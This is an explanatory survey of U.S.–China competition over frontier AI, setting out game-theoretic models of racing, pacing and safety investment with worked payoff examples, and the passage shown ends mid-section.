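# U.S.–China competition over frontier AI and the investment in safety

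## The question and the two competitors

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies do most of this work in both countries, and both governments treat the models as a source of wealth and military strength. Many of the people who build the models think they are dangerous. Criminals or terrorists could use a capable model for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and the people running a model could lose control of it. Guarding against these risks takes money, skilled staff, computing power and time that could otherwise go toward building a better model sooner.

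Will two rivals competing over frontier AI ever invest in safety? In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh describe the obstacle for companies, each of which may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Politicians reason the same way about countries. While weighing extra safety controls on American models in the summer of 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that the government had to avoid restrictions that would mean "we come in second to China" (Los Angeles Times, *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, 2026).

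### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety costs speed. Whatever a developer spends on making AI safer, it cannot spend on making AI more capable.
2. Speed decides who leads. The side that develops more slowly falls behind.
3. Leading matters greatly, for prosperity, for military power and perhaps for national survival.
4. So neither side will pay for safety.

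The conclusion also depends on the assumption that some other country is already racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify it in *Against racing to AGI*, where they reconstruct and reject the case for racing to build AGI (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work). The case fails without this assumption, because if China would hold back whenever the United States did, either country could invest in safety without falling behind.

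Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt the assumption. They do not find the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they see little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before the United States. They add that China may feel compelled to race if enough people insist that a race is on.

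The numbered premises also have weaknesses. In the first, Rendall and his co-authors hold that AGI is faster and easier to build for a developer that ignores safety. This seems right but incomplete, because some work on capability also serves safety by giving researchers capable models to study. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He considers the models of that time too weak for anyone to have learned much from them, but calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

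The second premise is weaker when a follower can learn from the leader through theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The most dramatic version of the third premise relies on a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such an advantage may require being many steps ahead, so a country only one step ahead might not gain it.

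Even someone who grants every premise must still decide how much to conclude, and people who discuss the subject slide between at least three claims:

- The underinvestment claim: competition leads each side to invest less in safety than both would choose if they decided together.
- The collapse claim: competition drives safety investment down to almost nothing, because whoever keeps paying drops out of the contest.
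- The futility claim: safety investment disappears whatever the institutions, so that laws, treaties and inspections cannot rescue it.

The three claims need very different evidence. The underinvestment claim could be true even if developers spend billions on safety, since it only compares what they spend with what would be best for both sides. The collapse claim becomes less plausible if leading developers keep up costly safety work for years and stay in the lead. One example of a common limit that binds every competitor at once and holds would refute the futility claim. Believing the underinvestment claim gives someone a reason to want a common rule, while the futility claim supports the opposite policy of racing.

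*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a compact version of the collapse claim. It assumes that each country i maximizes U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ, where mᵢ is its own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ > 0 is how much the rival's capability hurts it. Effort on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that raises this effort alone therefore lowers its own U, and in equilibrium both countries cut alignment to a "minimum viable floor", below the level best for the world.

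The algebra is correct, but the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. If a country's score included its own losses from a disaster, even a selfish government could benefit from some alignment effort. The result also holds only for countries that do not cooperate, so it does not support the futility claim.

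### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is whatever a developer or state gives up to make AI less likely to cause serious harm. This includes money and staff, and also computing power, because safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the people training the next model. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning very advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke this promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

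A developer that allows outside testing gives up some secrecy and control. Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its rivals.

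A developer can also invest in safety by delaying, either starting training later or holding back a finished model while testers work on it. Doing this deliberately so that safety work can catch up is called pacing. Delay is the part of safety investment most exposed to competition. A rich company can raise more capital and hire safety researchers without dismissing anyone else, but it cannot recover a month in which its rival kept working.

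Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come mostly from China. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by the software maker Mozilla that they trail the leading closed models by about four months. If the gap between the countries is similar, an American developer could hardly delay for a year on its own and stay ahead.

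Amodei's plan begins with one company's commitments, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally with authoritarian governments. It also aims to protect the American lead by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, improving defences against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

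### Two games, and which one the rivals are playing

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard games recur throughout the literature on AI competition, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use both. In each game, a country either restrains itself or races, which means developing capability as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. Only the ranking of each country's payoffs matters, not their size.

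The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| U.S. races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Talking does not help, because each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

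The assurance game, or stag hunt, takes its second name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. restrains itself | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| U.S. races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does best by matching the other, whether the other holds back (5 for restraint against 3 for racing) or races (1 for racing against 0 for restraint). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side has a reason to defect once each trusts the other to hold back.

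The trust need not be complete. Suppose Washington puts the chance of Chinese restraint at p. With these numbers, restraint yields 5p on average and racing yields 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better once p exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint yields 3p and racing yields 4p + 2(1 − p), so racing is better at every p. Better information about the rival can therefore be enough to make restraint the better choice in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it must come with a penalty for racing or the prospect that the rival will retaliate later.

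Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the first table, which shows how advocates of racing see the game, and reach the second by making three adjustments. They cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race endangers the winner too, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may never come. They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers further.

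The result depends mostly on the last adjustment. After the first two, racing and restraint have equal payoffs if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. Mutual restraint rises to 5 only when the last adjustment adds the benefits of cooperation that has yet to be organised. The second table is therefore closer to a description of what diplomacy could achieve than of where the two countries stand.

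The answer may also vary with the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats racing for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt.

The players may see no dilemma at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 points in a round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely, so both prefer mutual unsafe development. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma appears only when risk builds up over the whole game. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is now the chance that an unsafe player loses everything. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected score once p is above roughly 13%. Two governments that estimated the risk to be lower than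 that would have no reason to negotiate, however much they trusted each other.

The payoffs look as they do partly because of an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer that takes a risk with frontier AI keeps any profit, while the public shares the harm from any disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they counted any of society's losses as their own.

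A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence could set off an intense one, simply because it might let whoever develops it first take over the world.

### The competitors

In those tables, "the United States" and "China" each stand for multiple developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the front (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, many with unlikely origins.

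| Country | Developer | Background | Best-known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. | Anthropic | AI company | Claude |
| U.S. | OpenAI | AI company | GPT |
| U.S. | Google | Search and cloud company | Gemini |
| China | Alibaba | Online retail and cloud company | Qwen |
| China | DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | R1, V4 |
| China | Moonshot AI | Startup | Kimi |
| China | Z.ai | Offshoot of Tsinghua University | GLM |
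| China | ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Seedance (video) |
| China | Xiaomi | Consumer electronics company | MiMo |
| China | Meituan | Food-delivery company | LongCat |

The Chinese developers also include Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun. American frontier companies mostly keep their models closed, while many Chinese developers publish open weights and charge very little. The Los Angeles Times cites a test in which one complex task cost $0.03 with a DeepSeek model and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

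Gul thinks Chinese companies compete with one another as fiercely as they do with foreign companies. In the US, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety, though he also describes an incentive to improve it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Those companies then took more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

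Domestic competition complicates any remedy. An agreement between the U.S. and China would still leave OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the same customers, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

The governments influence these companies from outside. Washington restricts the chips that China can buy and helps decide who gets access to the most advanced American models. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that this control over access has pushed some customers toward Chinese models. Since September 2026, Washington has officially called artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI), regardless of how capable the system is. Chinese authorities tend to subsidise whole industries, mostly through local government, which intensifies competition among the firms.

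*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, also describes different goals. It argues that the United States has tied its hopes for economic growth to frontier AI, while China is making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer applications. If that is right, being first at the frontier is worth less to Beijing than to Washington, and a table that gives both countries the same payoffs is wrong about at least one of them.

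Six dates give the outline of the rivalry:

- 2017: Beijing's plans call for a Chinese AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030.
- October 2022: Washington cuts off China's access to the most powerful AI chips, which pushes Chinese developers toward models that need less computing power, as The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* relates.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights, and the chipmaker Nvidia loses almost 20% of its market value within days, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.
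- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which Mint judges only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing; Trump replies that the country cannot afford to lose its lead, as Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports; and the White House takes steps toward an AI incident hotline with Beijing.

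## Models in which each side chooses its level of safety once

In several models, each side chooses its level of safety once, at the start. The modeller then works out who wins and how likely the winner's AI is to cause a catastrophe. These models can show how much safety a country would give up and how that amount changes with the size of its lead, which a table with two options per country cannot.

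### The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first true AI. Many later models start from theirs. Each team has a capability c (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

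A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the lead by skimping. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

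s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. A lower level of safety would only add risk, because the leader already wins the race.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e = 1 and 0.6 when e = 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 when e = 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by conceding. With the same lead, the leader takes every precaution if e is 0.3 or lower.

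If the teams are exactly level, any enmity between them, however slight, reduces safety to 0 and makes disaster certain. This is the purest form of the collapse claim, and it depends on strong assumptions: the teams are exactly level, each has full knowledge of its rival, and the team with the higher score always wins.

The lead in this formula is also in units of safety, not months. A lead of 0.3 means that the follower would have to give up 0.3 of safety to draw level. Putting a four-month lead into the formula requires an estimate of how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions.

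*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings, which can reduce the effect of enmity (e) even if the rivals don't become friendlier. Giving half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits has the same effect on safety as halving e. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1 would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

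### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

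| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, whereas a team that knows it is level with a rival can tell that it would. Knowing everyone's capability can be better or worse than knowing only one's own. When teams know only their own, weak teams cut corners, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak, whereas when they know everyone's, it comes from close races.

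Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a large field is unlikely to produce a weak winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed.

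In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each company decides once what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

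Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately. This is consistent with the table, because learning how good a rival is can make a race closer, while getting the rival's research immediately removes the reason to race. In practice, companies don't meet this condition, because they publish late and keep some of their work private.

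### When luck can decide the race

Research involves luck, so a slightly weaker side sometimes wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for this in a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5, and more than 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

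Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a side's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Revealing capabilities could therefore reduce risk early in a technology's development and increase it near the end.

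Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | U.S.–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet boasting led American planners to believe they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases fit the theory, but one case per cell is too few to test it. Most of them also show how hard a state competed but provide little evidence of how much safety it gave up to do so.

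Two extensions of the model bear on the U.S. and China. If the loser's work can also cause a disaster, both sides invest less in safety, because each controls a smaller part of the total risk. The other extension is based on the assumption that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy is still less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy.

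### When regulation helps and when it does harm

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players copy the strategies of those who are doing well, as in models of evolution, rather than working out a best strategy. Each player can develop safely, at a cost and at normal speed, or unsafely, at v times that speed. Some players start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. With probability p, an unsafe player loses everything it has gained.

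When the final prize is close and large, two unsafe players finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better with safety when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, with the same speed and risk as above. Safety has the advantage in spreading only if its payoffs against the two kinds of opponent add up to more, which requires 1/2 > (3/2)v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

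If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they separate three zones:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also best for the group. Enforcing safety here costs the players more than it saves.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although everyone would do better if all were safe. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78%, players become safe without being forced, and regulation adds nothing.

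Adding players widens the middle zone and eliminates the top one, since a single unsafe player can beat the rest. If the prize is distant, income along the way matters more, and most players stay safe. Han and colleagues find that in some of these cases the players would do better by taking more risk, and a regulator should encourage it. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find less need for regulation when a few players have far more connections than the rest, because many others copy those few. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests a game of this kind on people.

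The finding that regulation does harm depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, and a developer loses no more than its winnings in a disaster. Running a 30% risk of disaster can therefore count as good for the group. This measure may be reasonable for a failed product, but it is a poor one for a catastrophe that also kills people who had no share in the winnings.

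### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let catastrophe cost more than the prize is worth. Two states compete for superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. A pausing state takes every precaution (s = 1). A racing state has s = 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The authors chose 15% after reading surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The result depends on four variables:

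- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all).
- The cost of catastrophe, C, has no upper limit. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the amount of luck in the race.

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs are the special case C = 0, with W playing the role of enmity. At maximum enmity, a state in their model regards catastrophe as no worse than defeat.

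A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is its chance of losing if both pause. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For equally capable states, the two formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
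|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

In the top row, a government should match a rival's pause if it thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put C much higher than 1.6. The threshold is lower when luck matters more or the prize is smaller.

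The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, C is low and both states race. Trust is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race otherwise. In Safe Harmony, C is so high that each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, which requires a gap between the states, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

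In this model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 pauses at any C (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1). The same lead gave a safety level of only 0.3 at maximum enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because the follower here can gain only 0.15 by racing, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can abandon safety altogether. However, the follower will match the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.9, so a comfortable American lead could make restraint easier for Washington and harder for Beijing.

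Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe a problem of trust. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also think that racing to build it would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

Two features of Roussel and colleagues' model deserve some suspicion. A pausing state can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, so the "pause" is closer to careful development than to a ban. The model also uses a single figure, 15%, to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Lowering this figure to 5% raises the threshold for matching a rival's pause from 1.6 to 2.9, but lowering the danger without lowering the speed would raise it further.

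### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Two states are close to deploying AGI. It is safe with probability π, and then the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

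- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels, so a state deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If π = 0.85, I = 10, D = 200 and V = 30, deploying first yields 25.5 − 30 − 10 = −14.5, and letting the rival deploy first yields −30. The state therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 12 to 47, and doubling D raises the upper limit to about 82 without changing the lower one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar among firms, which race in a large enough market even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

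Tan includes catastrophe in the formula and shows how it drops out, so readers can see what the result depends on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does not do this.

The result depends first on what the state expects its rival to do. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and leaves out the case in which neither deploys. If both wait, each avoids the gamble and gets 0 instead of −14.5, so a state that is sure its rival will wait should wait too. Throughout the suicide region, the payoffs resemble those of an assurance game, and Tan studies the outcome in which trust has already failed. Tan defends this choice by arguing that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would do enough harm.

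The other assumption is that one state's restraint does not make the world safer, since Tan treats the AI as equally dangerous whoever deploys it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning safely (with σ = 0.1), so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. That reduction is worth more as C rises, and when C is high enough it justifies pausing even while the rival races. If the reduction were zero, as Tan assumes, no value of C would justify it.

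Tan's cancellation also requires the two states to be equally safe. If a state believes that its own AI is safer, its incentive to deploy first grows by D × (π of its own AI − π of the rival's), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If π is 0.85 for its own AI and 0.75 for the rival's, and D = 200, the premium is 20. This is twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Conversely, a state that believed its rival's AI was safer would have a reason to let the rival deploy first, and a larger D would strengthen that reason.

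Tan also works out what would close the suicide region, so none of this supports the futility claim. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser about 43% of the prize would close it. So would requiring a state to post collateral of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, and to forfeit it if the state deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no one could post that much. No authority could collect such a deposit from Washington or Beijing either, so sharing the prize looks more practical between states, though the loser would have to be able to believe the promise to share.

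### Which beliefs make racing rational

These models are most useful for identifying the beliefs that would justify a policy. Racing is rational for a government that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe. It is also rational for one that fears catastrophe far more than defeat but is convinced that its rival will go ahead anyway and be no more careful. Evidence that the rival was willing to stop might be enough to persuade the second government not to race, but the first would have to change its mind about the danger.

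The models cannot show which of these descriptions, if either, fits the U.S. or Chinese government. President Trump's worry about coming second to China suggests that he thinks winning matters a great deal, but his estimate of C can't be inferred from it. An official who put the risk at 1% could express the same worry as one who put it at 15%.

Roussel and colleagues try to fill the gap. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' warnings, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence, mostly from Western countries and none of it later than 2025, shows concern, but it does not show that any government puts C above 1.6. They acknowledge that they treat C as an objective quantity although each state may have its own estimate, and that leaders facing an election may not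 pursue their country's long-term interest.

A side that chooses only once also cannot learn what its rival believes by slowing down a little and watching how the rival responds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, because they may change speed or pause at any time.

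## Models in which the leader can slow down

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two developers chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. A developer that races pulls ahead of safety, but it can keep pace with safety by moving at speed g.

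The risk of a catastrophe depends on how far the more capable developer's capabilities are ahead of safety. There is no risk while they are level with safety or behind it. Once they are ahead, there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard can grow as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because the existing model stays ahead until safety catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits.

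Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is larger than β, both developers earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the two have equal capability and safety has kept up with it. If both race instead of moving at speed g, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing together is worthwhile only if the hazard is smaller than this. If a leader expects its rival to race regardless, slowing to speed g reduces its profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because the rival does not slow down too. It would therefore slow down only if the hazard were larger.

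Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant level that would make racing exactly as costly. Call a pattern of behaviour stable if neither developer would gain by departing from it alone. There are then three regions:

- Effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β): racing is stable and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- Effective hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: racing and pacing are both stable.
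- Effective hazard above (1 − g)α: pacing is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where the leader starts level with safety and the follower starts a little behind. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader does best to wait for it. If the follower will race regardless, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing earns 0.3448. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race, and if the race never stops, catastrophe is eventually certain. As in the assurance game, the outcome depends on what the leader expects the follower to do.

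If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

### What moves the boundaries

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because a developer then gives up less speed by keeping level with safety. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both boundaries, so a constant hazard of 0.4, which had allowed only racing, would also allow pacing. Greater danger and greater patience favour pacing too. Patience matters because the worst hazards can come late in a race, and an impatient developer discounts them. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, safety progress alone cannot rule out racing, which remains stable at some levels of danger however close g comes to 1.

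If the rivalry is more bitter and β rises from 1 to 1.8, a developer loses nearly as much from a rival's progress as it gains from its own. The two then gain almost nothing by racing together, so the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and mutual pacing becomes possible at much lower risk. But the upper boundary stays at 1, so racing is stable over the same range as before, and the outcome depends even more on what each rival expects of the other.

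The model so far assumes that each developer can see how capable the other is. Companies actually keep new models to themselves for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it where the rival can see it. A developer that races in secret has built a lead of L(1 − g) by the time its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With g = 0.5, a six-month lag gives the secret racer a lasting lead of three months of full-speed work.

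In the middle region, pacing is therefore sustainable only if the lag is short enough. With α, β and g at their original values and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag the formula allows is 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, could shorten the lag by examining models before release. A company might welcome them out of self-interest, because a rival that can see it pacing has less reason to race.

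In the models where each side chooses once, knowing a rival's capability could make a close race more dangerous. In this section's models, that knowledge also deters cheating, because each side can respond to what it sees.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from developing new capability. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow, racing forever can be stable, and it ends in certain disaster. The same is true if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each developer is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops first. Even faster detection removes this problem.

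Both papers are about profit-maximising firms, and they suggest only in footnotes that the results may apply to the United States and China. A government that counts its citizens' lives among its losses should find restraint easier than a firm does. But governments keep military work secret, so the lag may be long. The pacing strategy also requires the leader to wait while the follower races to catch up. The United States would have to give up its lead before restraint became mutual, whereas Amodei's plan for pacing tries to protect that lead.

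### A prize for one company and a hazard for all

Gan models the race between companies in months and percentages, and calls the transition to AI that surpasses human experts in every field a "takeoff". In the model, each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company, while reaching takeoff early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

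With three companies racing, one more month of delay lowers the expected value of the prize to the company that delays by 0.25% because it discounts the future, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. One company's delay reduces the hazard only a third as much as a delay by all three, so a company would accept the extra month only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that delays all three, one of them still wins the prize, so a cut of 0.25% is enough.

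This gap produces very different races:

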